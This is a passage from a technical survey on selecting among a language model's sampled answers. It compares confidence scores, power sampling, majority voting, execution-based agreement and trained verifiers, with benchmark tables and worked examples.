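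The correlations across prompts showed a similar trend. Zenn and Geiping plotted them against accuracy, with one point for each combination of model, method and benchmark, and found a correlation of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. However, the points cluster by benchmark, so part of the trend may be a difference between mathematics and instruction-following. Raising a model's accuracy on one task might not strengthen the correlation across prompts as much as the trend suggests.

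If log-probability mostly follows the model's usual answer, it helps most on prompts where a random choice would probably be right anyway. When 90% of the answers to a prompt are right, choosing at random leaves at most 10 percentage points to gain. A good selector could add 90 points on a prompt where only 10% are right, but log-probability would tend to pick a wrong answer there.

The voting results fit this account. On low-temperature answers to MATH500, GPQA and MMLU, weighting each vote by the answer's probability often did worse than counting every vote equally. With raw probabilities as weights, one candidate can decide the result, because an advantage of 10 in log-probability multiplies its weight by about 22,000. Voting over answers from Power-SMC mostly did better than an ordinary vote on MATH500 and mostly did worse on GPQA and MMLU. Zenn and Geiping also trained base models on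 the models' own selected answers, and again the clearest gains were on MATH500.

These results leave out much of current practice. The models were small, N never exceeded 32, and answers were limited to 3,072 tokens. Zenn and Geiping turned off Qwen3's thinking mode because the model often used up its tokens on lengthy reasoning before it answered. A temperature of 0.25 also produces few garbled answers. Pools drawn at a temperature of 1 contain more, and log-probability may be better at rejecting garbled answers than at ranking sensible ones.

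### Scoring reasoning with the logic removed

A confidence score could pick correct answers because it responds to valid reasoning, or because correct answers tend to be better written. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tried to separate these two explanations by damaging the reasoning before scoring it. They sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The questions came from MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, GSM8K (school-level word problems), and two sets of logic questions, LogiQA and AR-LSAT. For each question, they selected an answer by mean log-probability, entropy or self-certainty.

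They then repeated the selection with altered scores. The candidates and their final answers stayed the same, and only the text or model used for scoring changed:

- They scored each reasoning step without the steps before it, and in a stricter version without the question either.
- They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to compute the scores.
- They shuffled the sentences of the reasoning.
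- They cut off the end of the reasoning, or had GPT-4o-mini reword each step separately.

If a score depends on how one step follows from another, these changes should worsen selection. Kim and Kim report an average loss of less than one percentage point and conclude that the scores mainly measure fluency and familiar answer formats.

Their average combines three scores that moved in different directions. The figures below, from their full results, show the percentage of selected answers that were correct, averaged over the three models and five benchmarks.

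| Score | Unaltered | Sentences shuffled | Scored by the 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 38.7 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Entropy | 37.1 | 37.4 | 35.7 |
| Mean log-probability | 33.7 | 34.7 | 36.6 |

Shuffling made little difference to any of them, which supports Kim and Kim's conclusion. With the small model, self-certainty lost 2.2 points and entropy 1.4, but log-probability gained 2.9, so the overall average barely moved. Most of that gain came from Llama. Llama's mean log-probability didn't measure the validity of the mathematics on MATH-500, where the answers it scored highest were right 21.0% of the time, compared with 33.6% when a model one sixteenth the size did the scoring.

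Hiding the earlier steps did more damage in some cases. These are results for self-certainty.

| Model and benchmark | Unaltered | Earlier steps hidden | Question hidden too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 52.0 | 45.5 | 42.9 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 46.2 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Phi, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 46.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Phi, AR-LSAT | 20.9 | 22.2 | 25.2 |
| Average of all 15 combinations | 38.7 | 37.3 | 36.6 |

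Llama's loss of almost ten points on 500 problems is too large to attribute to chance. Qwen's nine-point loss on GPQA-Diamond is weaker evidence because it amounts to 18 of 198 questions, but the same combination also fell to 44.4% after shuffling. With the small model as scorer, it fell to 45.0% in the full results, although a summary table in the same paper lists 32.8%. The paper's text also describes losses of more than ten points for Phi on GPQA-Diamond. These are probably an error in the baseline, because Phi averaged only 24.9% there before masking, which is about what guessing would give.

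Several of the other combinations could hardly have shown a loss. Qwen solved about 95% of MATH-500 whichever score selected the answer, and Kim and Kim tested cutting and rewording only on this combination. On AR-LSAT, which has five options per question, most results were close to the 20% expected from guessing, so there was little ability to select correct answers that could be lost. All three models scored between 30% and 36% on GSM8K, which is much easier than MATH-500, so the grading probably missed many correct answers.

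The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Kim and Kim's. Much of the information that confidence scores use remains when the logical links are removed, but self-certainty does use those links on some tasks. A score that measures only fluency can still be useful, since a garbled solution is less likely to be right than a clean one, but it can't be expected to catch a false step in a well-written solution.

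### The best case for probability

The strongest results in favour of probability come from power sampling, which Karan and Du proposed in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) as an alternative to further training. It tries to draw one answer from the sharpened distribution, usually with α = 4, instead of choosing among finished answers. An answer twice as probable as another under the original model is then 16 times as likely to be drawn.

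Lowering the temperature to 1/α has a different effect because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model can start its answer with A or B. A leads to one continuation with a total probability of 0.40, and B leads to two with 0.30 each. At a temperature of 0.25, the chance of starting with A is 0.40⁴ / (0.40⁴ + 0.60⁴), or 16%. Under the sharpened distribution, it is 0.40⁴ / (0.40⁴ + 0.30⁴ + 0.30⁴), or 61%. Karan and Du use a similar example to argue that power sampling avoids tokens that look good at first but lead only to improbable continuations, and they connect such tokens with failures in reasoning. Favoring A is a disadvantage, however, if B's two continuations are the right answer in different words.

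Nobody can compute the sharpened probabilities directly, because that would require adding up a term for every possible answer. Karan and Du use a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, a standard method that needs only the ratio of two probabilities:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
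3. Accept the rewritten text with probability min{1, [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old) / q(new)}, where q(new) is the chance of proposing the new text and q(old) is the chance of proposing the old one in return.
4. Repeat the second and third steps ten times, then move on to the next block.

Low-temperature proposals already favour probable text, and the q terms correct for this. On MATH500 the method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives Karan and Du's accuracies, in per cent, for two of their three models. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that makes correct answers more probable. Here, the training used mathematics problems.

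| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA-Diamond | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

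Low temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement. Across all three models, power sampling scored 1.5 to 14.7 points higher than low-temperature sampling on these benchmarks. Its lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi means little, because GRPO training had made Phi worse than the base model.

Sampling from a sharpened distribution is also different from taking the maximum. Zenn and Geiping show that the sharpened distribution is the distribution q over answers that maximises

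E_q[log p(y | x)] + H(q) / α,

where H(q) is the entropy of q. It trades higher log-probability against variety, and variety stops counting only as α goes to infinity. Suppose a model has one answer with a probability of 0.002 and 998 others with 0.001 each. A selector that takes the maximum from a large enough pool returns the first answer every time. With α = 4, power sampling returns it in 1.6% of cases. If that answer happens to be a bad one, power sampling is therefore much safer. Karan and Du found the best accuracy on MATH500 at α = 4, with similar results for other values from 2 upwards, and they warn that maximising likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning. Their samples also stayed varied enough that, with many attempts per problem, coverage matched that of the original model.

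Several later papers made the method more efficient. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that sharpening matters mainly at a few uncertain points in a text, so they concentrate the rewriting there. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces rewriting with an estimate of how probable the continuations of each option are, and cuts waiting time more than tenfold. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial answers in parallel, weights each one, and periodically copies those with high weights and drops the rest. It matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 model-benchmark combinations and was 7 to 40 times faster.

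### Whether the gains come from sharpening

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these samplers don't reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In one Power-SMC run with 64 partial answers, a handful held nearly all the weight within 64 tokens, and the final answers had only six distinct beginnings among them. The original sampler decided whether to accept a rewrite almost entirely by whether it was more probable. Both samplers therefore behaved much like a search for high-probability text.

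Talwar and colleagues tested this idea by comparing Power-SMC with best-of-N. They also built a simple search that extends 16 answers at once. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four with the highest log-probability and copies them. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base, MATH500 | Same, GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | Same, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Same, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
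| One low-temperature answer | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Best-of-N, summed log-probability | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N, mean log-probability | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Search with copying | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |

On MATH500, the simple search came within about a point of Power-SMC for every model. Choosing by mean log-probability gave part of the gain for two models and all of it for the third. On GPQA, no method improved the result by more than 1.4 points, and the search with copying made every model worse. This agrees with Zenn and Geiping's finding that MATH500 is the exception.

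Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution closely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best results for that model in their comparison. Phi scored 43.6% on MATH500, worse than with Power-SMC. The Qwen base model collapsed into answers that were far too short, which summed log-probability tends to favor. The approximate samplers avoided this failure because they stayed far from the sharpened distribution.

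Results are also less favourable on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests Karan and Du's sampler on the AIME with Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024 was 10.0% with or without the sampler. On the 30 problems from 2025, it rose from 9.6% to 13.8%, but greedy decoding reached 13.3% with a fraction of the compute. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

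Power sampling assumes that, among continuations of one prompt, the more probable ones tend to be correct. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same short title as Karan and Du's, states this assumption explicitly. The results above support it for mathematics problems of moderate difficulty and, in Karan and Du's experiments, for short programs, but give little reason to assume it elsewhere.

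### Subtracting what is probable anyway

If a score mixes fluency with reasoning, one repair is to measure the fluency separately and take it away. Kim and Kim's contrastive score is

contrastive score = R − α·R̂,

where R is an ordinary confidence score, R̂ is the same score with the question and earlier steps hidden, and α is 0.5. (This α is a weight and has nothing to do with the power in power sampling.) Suppose a stock phrase has a mean log-probability of −0.1 both in context and alone. It scores −0.1 + 0.05, or −0.05. A line of algebra that follows from the previous one might have −0.3 in context but −1.5 alone, and it scores −0.3 + 0.75, or +0.45. The ordinary score prefers the stock phrase, and the contrastive score prefers the algebra.

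The idea is close to the Coder-Reviewer score, but Kim and Kim's reference hides the earlier steps as well as the question.

The gain was small. With self-certainty as R, average accuracy rose from 38.72% to 39.11%. The largest improvement was 1.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, or about nine more correct selections out of 594 across the three models, while accuracy fell slightly on GSM8K and AR-LSAT. With log-probability or entropy as R, the gain was a little under one point. When R̂ was computed with the question but without the earlier steps, self-certainty did slightly worse than with no subtraction. In a separate test of α values, the contrastive score at α = 0.5 was higher than plain self-certainty for Phi but lower for Qwen and Llama. A developer could reasonably try the contrastive score, but these results don't show that it fixes the problem.

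Robot control offers a larger test of the same idea. A vision-language-action model turns camera images, the robot's own position and a written instruction into tokens that encode a movement. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that choosing the most probable of several movements helps in some cases. However, models that have practised a task often memorise the demonstrations, so their samples are nearly identical. Their method, MG-Select, scores a candidate by how far the instruction or position changes the model's predictions:

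score = Σ_i KL(Q_i ‖ P_i), with KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ_j Q(j) log [Q(j) / P(j)].

P_i is the model's distribution for token i given all its inputs, and Q_i is its distribution when the instruction, the position or both are hidden. The sum covers the first five tokens. Jang and colleagues flatten Q_i with a temperature of 4 because a sharply peaked reference worked poorly. If Q_i gave every token the same probability, each term would equal that token's self-certainty.

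On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, they compared several ways of choosing a movement after training on 100 demonstrations per task.

| Method | N | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 42.7 |
| One sample | 1 | 43.8 |
| Self-certainty (uniform Q) | 4 | 46.5 |
| Likelihood | 4 | 46.8 |
| MG-Select | 4 | 48.1 |

Selecting by plain likelihood accounts for 3.0 of the 4.3 points that MG-Select gains over one sample. The remaining 1.3 points are less secure because they depend on the settings. Adding up all the tokens instead of the first five gave 44.5%, and leaving the reference at a temperature of 1 gave 44.3%, both below plain likelihood. Jang and colleagues report these tests on the same benchmark as the main result, so the chosen settings may partly fit its noise. More candidates didn't reliably help either, with success rates of 46.1% for 16 candidates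 and 48.4% for 64.

With 30 demonstrations per task, success on the eight pick-and-place tasks rose from 5.3% to 14.2%, which Jang and colleagues describe as a 168% improvement. Most of the gain came with extra training in which the model sometimes had to act without its instruction or position, and without that training MG-Select reached 7.2%. On a real robot arm, the trained version succeeded in 46 of 96 trials on familiar tasks, compared with 36 for the original model. On two tasks with new objects, MG-Select without extra training succeeded in 23 of 32 trials, compared with 17. Neither real-world test included selection by likelihood, so we can't tell from them how much the subtraction itself contributed.

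### A short test on labelled prompts

A developer can find out whether a confidence score is worth keeping by testing it on a few hundred labelled prompts from the real task, sampling candidates the same way the deployed system will.

1. Set aside prompts whose candidates are all right or all wrong, because no selector can change the result on them.
2. On each remaining prompt, take 1 if the top-scoring candidate is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtract the share of candidates that are right. The average of these differences is the gain over random choice. With 300 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.5, its 95% interval is about ±5.7 points.
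3. Compute the gain separately for prompts where most candidates are right and prompts where most are wrong.
4. Compute the scores again with the question removed and repeat the selection. This needs a model that returns probabilities for supplied text.
5. Repeat the second step with half as many candidates per prompt.

Suppose the score improves accuracy by 8 points overall, with a gain of 20 on prompts where most candidates are right and a loss of 4 where most are wrong. The score is then mainly selecting the model's most common answer, and a plain vote would probably work as well if answers are short enough to compare. If the gain is still 7 points when candidates are scored without the question, the score is mostly rejecting badly written candidates, and a filter for repetition and missing answers may work as well. If half as many candidates give at least the same gain, the extra samples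 are wasted. The score is worth keeping on its own when the whole interval for its gain is above zero and the gain is clearly smaller without the question. If the interval includes zero, the developer needs either more labelled prompts or a selector that uses information beyond the model's own probabilities.

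## Choosing with tests, proof checkers and votes

For some tasks, a program can check the answer directly. Unit tests run a function and compare its outputs with the expected ones, a proof checker confirms every step of a formal proof, and a simulator calculates how a circuit would behave. A developer who has such a check should try it first. Without one, the developer can take a vote if the answers are short enough to compare, or look for the candidate most similar to the rest if they are longer. None of these methods requires a trained scorer.

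### Checking answers with a program

A correct function passes its tests whether the model wrote it fifty times or once. If the check is always accurate, the selector returns a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one, so the selection gap is zero and the success rate equals coverage.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated sampling helps when unit tests check each attempt. It used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues that a model must resolve by editing the code. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used stronger models, solved 43%. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue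 with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

The 56% is coverage, because the same tests were used to select the patches and to grade them. An engineer with a new bug usually has the project's existing tests but none for the behaviour the fix should produce, so would probably do worse.

Tests also give wrong results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which could pass a patch on one run and fail it on the next. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Some of these problems allowed several outputs, but the tests accepted only one. Tests that pass wrong programs are a more serious problem, because they limit how much further sampling can help. A proof checker is much more reliable, although it only verifies a proof of the formal statement,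 which may be a poor translation of the original problem.

Coverage also grows more slowly than a model's average accuracy suggests. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample (Iyengar, 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*).

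Repeated sampling with checks has reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a major programming contest for school students. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on the contest's problems in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. The official grader is an accurate check, but contestants can submit only 50 programs per problem to it. Only the best result on each part of a problem counts. When the model wrote 50 programs for each part, the system scored 332 points out of 600. With 5,000 programs it scored 447, enough for a gold medal. It would have scored higher with unlimited submissions, and the difference grew as the model wrote more programs, because the system had to choose its submissions from a larger pool.

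### Adding up the routes to one answer

Many questions have no automatic check but do have a short final answer, so a majority vote is possible. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, explain it as a way of adding up probabilities. If r is the reasoning and a the final answer, then

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r, a | x),

where the sum covers every line of reasoning that ends in a. An answer's share of the votes is an estimate of this total. Unlike log-probability, a vote therefore doesn't penalise an answer for being split among many texts.

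Suppose a wrong answer has one derivation, with probability 0.10, and the right answer has five, each with probability 0.05. The wrong derivation is the most probable text, but the right answer has a total probability of 0.25. Suppose also that the remaining 0.65 is spread over so many rare answers that none is likely to appear twice, and that the vote breaks ties at random. The table gives the chance that each selector returns the right answer.

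| N | Highest log-probability | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 48% | 36% |
| 10 | 34% | 71% |
| 20 | 12% | 87% |
| 40 | 1% | 95% |

Log-probability does better than voting with four samples, because most answers get only one vote and the wrong derivation is often absent. Larger pools nearly always contain the wrong derivation, and log-probability selects it. Voting keeps improving as the pool grows, because 40 samples contain about ten copies of the right answer and only four of the wrong one.

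Wang and colleagues found that the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM solved 56.5% of the GSM8K word problems with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote among 40 samples. Weighting the votes by probability did not improve accuracy further. On a GPT-3 model, choosing the sample with the highest log-probability improved accuracy, but by much less than a vote among the same number of samples. Most of the benefit of voting came from the first five or ten samples.

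### Where voting levels off

As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its total probability. The vote therefore settles on the model's most common answer, and after that more samples don't change the result. If that answer is wrong, a larger pool makes the vote more likely to choose it.

When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples on MATH from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried selecting answers with a majority vote, a reward model and a vote weighted by the reward model, and the largest improvement among the three over that range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. All three methods had levelled off by roughly a hundred to a few hundred samples. This is expected for the majority vote, since a correct answer that appears in 1% of the samples can't outvote a common wrong one.

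Those rare correct answers were probably not lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers from the easier GSM8K benchmark and found sound reasoning in more than 90%, including most of the solutions to problems the model rarely solved. A selector that could judge reasoning could therefore help identify correct answers, even rare ones.

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that this failure can persist at any sample size. They measure regret, the reward of the best possible answer minus that of the submitted answer. In their hard case, several wrong answers are each more probable than the right one. Once the pool is large enough for the vote shares to settle, the regret stays above a fixed constant however many more samples the model draws. For a plain vote with one submission, such cases exist whenever the right answer has a probability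 of one third or less.

Weighting each vote by its exact reward doesn't always help. Suppose the right answer to a prompt has probability 0.1 and reward 1, and a partly correct answer has probability 0.3 and reward 0.5. The weighted totals are 0.10 and 0.15, so the worse answer still wins. The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show how often such prompts occur.

Di and colleagues suggest discarding rare answers first and then choosing among the rest with a reward model. On MATH-500, with 500 samples from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method solved between 86.0% and 87.4% of the problems, depending on the cut-off for rare answers. The plain vote solved 86.4%, which is five fewer of the 500 problems than the best cut-off, and the reward model alone solved 83.6%.

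On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

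These results are compatible because a single sample can be right by luck. If 30% of a model's samples on a question are right and 40% agree on one wrong option, a vote among 64 samples is right only about 17% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample. A weak model has many questions like this, and voting lowers its accuracy somewhat on each. Average accuracy can still rise because voting gains a lot on a few questions, up to 70 percentage points in Bahuguna's data. On average, the vote was still slightly more accurate than one sample.

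Voting also helps less when a model is already reliable. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) finds that with modern models the gains level off early and accuracy sometimes declines with many samples. It recommends voting only on difficult problems. Bahuguna's results narrow that advice to problems of intermediate difficulty, where voting helps most. On these problems, the model is often wrong but its most common answer is still right.

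When a model reasons before answering, its errors become rarer but harder to outvote, because they match more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, using five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Across the eight models in the study, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on MATH-500, with or without reasoning.

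When a majority vote is wrong, the pool of samples may not contain the right answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 problems from recent mathematics contests. A vote among 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and the pool contained the right answer 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the pool contained the right answer in only 43% of cases, so no selector could have corrected the other 57%.

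New answers can correct some of those errors. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve the problem and replaced the vote's answer if enough programs agreed on a different one. Requiring agreement from six of the eight corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100, only about four problems per model, without replacing any correct ones. Eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning by the same model rarely changed the vote. Eight answers from a stronger model helped the weakest model, but letting the stronger model vote alone worked better.

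### Choosing the candidate most like the others

Minimum Bayes risk selection extends voting to programs and other long answers. It replaces exact matches with a measure of similarity, written sim, and returns the candidate that is most similar to the others overall:

y* = argmax over i of Σ_{j≠i} sim(y_i, y_j).

The name comes from statistics, where Bayes risk means expected loss. Here the loss is dissimilarity, and the other candidates stand in for the unknown right answer. If sim is 1 for matching final answers and 0 otherwise, the result is a majority vote.

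For code, a natural way to compare two programs is to check whether they do the same thing. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) runs every candidate on a test input and counts two programs as equal if their outputs match. The method doesn't require knowing the correct output. If three of five programs return 7, one returns 9 and one crashes, the selector uses log-probability to choose among the three that returned 7. A program that crashes matches nothing, including other programs that crash.

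With 25 candidates from a Codex model, this method produced correct database queries for 63.6% of the questions in the Spider benchmark, compared with 48.5% for a single random sample and 50.8% for greedy decoding. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, it solved 58.2%. The method beat both summed and mean log-probability on all three datasets in the study. Selection by mean log-probability again got worse as the pool grew, because it favours repetitive programs.

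Part of the benefit came from discarding programs that crashed. Selection by log-probability improved considerably when Shi and colleagues removed those programs first. On Spider, choosing the runnable query with the highest summed log-probability even beat selection by agreement. A developer who can run the candidates but has no tests therefore has reason to compare both methods.

If running the code is impractical, the selector can compare the candidates' text. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* counts the distinct tokens that each pair of candidates shares and picks the candidate with the highest average count. A second version gives more weight to tokens and candidates that the model assigned high probability. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the program selected from 25 candidates passed all the tests.

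| Model and benchmark | Random | Mean log-probability | Word overlap | Overlap with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-002, HumanEval | 43.5 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 56.8 |
| Codex-002, MBPP | 53.6 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Llama-30B, HumanEval | 20.7 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-13B, MBPP | 18.5 | 19.7 | 18.3 | 19.9 |

Word overlap needs no probabilities, yet it equalled or beat mean log-probability in three of these four cases. Combining the two was best in all four. The gains were smaller for ordinary text, where a shared word is weaker evidence of shared meaning than it is in code. In German-to-English translation with Codex-002, mean log-probability scored 33.2 BLEU, word overlap 31.6 and the combination 34.0.

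Agreement between programs has the same limit as a vote, because a common mistake can form the largest group. Samadi and colleagues encountered this at the Olympiad. They had the model write generators for test inputs and validators to check whether each input obeys the problem's rules. They kept the inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted, ran all the candidates on 100 of these inputs, and grouped candidates with identical outputs. They then compared several ways to choose which groups to submit first. The scores below are for 5,000 candidates per part and at most 50 submissions per problem.

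| How the submissions were chosen | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| At random, without grouping | 300 |
| Largest groups first | 300 |
| Groups whose outputs were most common | 314 |
| Groups that won the most comparisons | 447 |

Choosing the largest groups, which is essentially the method of Shi and colleagues, did no better than chance. In the last method, a language model compared programs from different groups in pairs. Each group was represented by its program with the longest reasoning and had ten comparisons, and the groups with the most wins went first. The results come from a single contest with six problems, but the difference of more than 130 points is large. On hard problems like these, running the code still helps to group candidates, but a model's judgement has replaced group size for ranking them.

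Trained models are also replacing word overlap where developers can't easily run the tests. *SWE-World* (2026) uses a model to predict the test report from a patch. Using these predictions to choose among eight attempts raised the share of solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%.

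## Training a scorer to choose among candidates

Many tasks have no test to run, and majority voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. A trained scorer can help in both cases because it learns from labels that record the task reward of earlier candidates. Token probabilities don't contain this information. Suppose solutions that divide by an unknown without checking for zero are usually labeled wrong. A scorer can learn to give such solutions low scores, even when they are fluent and most candidates reach the same answer.

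### From labels to a scorer

1. Collect prompts from the task and sample several candidates for each, using the model and settings of the system that will be deployed.
2. Label every candidate with its task reward, by running tests, checking final answers or asking people.
3. Train a scorer to predict the labels, or to put the better candidates first.
4. On prompts that the training didn't use, measure the recovered share, the part of the possible gain over random choice that the scorer achieves.

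The last step has to split the data by prompt. If candidates for one question appear on both sides of the split, the scorer can memorise the answer and look much better than it is.

In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a version of this procedure for mathematics. They started from 32,000 problems, took one solution to each from ten reasoning models, and graded the final answers with a program. They then discarded every problem on which all ten solutions were right or all ten were wrong, since these offered no choice between right and wrong solutions to learn from, and kept the remaining 11,420. For the scorer, they took a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs one number.

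How well a scorer works depends partly on which model wrote the answers. An earlier version of the study, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues' *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, also trained a scorer with 7 billion parameters. With large pools the bigger scorer was generally better, but the smaller one consistently beat it on solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers had built the smaller scorer from that same model, and they suggest that the scorer was more familiar with its solutions.

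### Outcome verifiers

An outcome verifier gives one score to a finished answer. Cobbe and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2021, with verifiers for mathematical word problems. The simplest training method treats the task as predicting whether an answer is right. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the verifier's estimate of the probability that it is right, the loss is the cross-entropy

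L = −c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p).

A verifier can reduce this loss a great deal without learning to choose among a prompt's candidates. Suppose 90% of the answers to an easy prompt are right, but only 10% of the answers to a hard prompt are. A verifier that gives 0.9 to every answer on the easy prompt and 0.1 to every answer on the hard one leaves all the candidates for each prompt tied, but its average loss is 0.33, less than half the 0.69 it would get by always guessing 0.5.

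Montgomery and colleagues instead used a ranking loss, which compares right and wrong answers to the same problem. If R is the set of right answers, W the set of wrong ones and r an answer's score, then

L = −(1 / |R||W|) Σ_{i∈R} Σ_{j∈W} log σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. They added a small penalty that keeps the scores near zero. With this loss, the verifier that only recognises easy prompts stays at 0.69, because every difference within a prompt is zero.

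Montgomery and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote, N = 32 | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest verifier score, N = 32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
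| Vote weighted by verifier score | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Average score with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Picking the highest-scoring solution beat a single sample on every dataset but lost to a plain vote on all three mathematics sets. Its accuracy soon levelled off as the pool grew, and sometimes fell, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution with a very high score.

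Combining the scores with votes avoids much of this. One method, the weighted vote, adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer. The other takes an answer's average score and subtracts α ln N / (n + 1), where n is the number of solutions that gave it. With N = 32 and α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.16 for one that appears ten times. On an AIME problem described in the earlier version of the study, which used a slightly different penalty, this second method picked the correct answer, 113. Voting alone picked 115, the most common answer, and the verifier alone picked 250, from a wrong solution with a high score.

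The gains over voting are small. On AIME 2025 the best combination leads by 2.5 points, which is less than one problem out of 30. The published intervals of about ±0.5 points don't establish that this lead is real, because Montgomery and colleagues computed them as if a thousand redraws from each problem's pool were independent tests. The stronger evidence is that both combinations beat the vote on all four benchmarks, including GPQA, whose science questions are unlike the training data.

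### Reading the model's own hidden state

A verifier with billions of parameters has to process every candidate again. Some scorers avoid this by reusing the hidden states that the generating model computed as it wrote the candidate. A hidden state is a list of a few thousand numbers that each layer of a language model computes at each token. The last layer's hidden state determines the next token's probabilities, but hidden states can contain information that those probabilities don't show.

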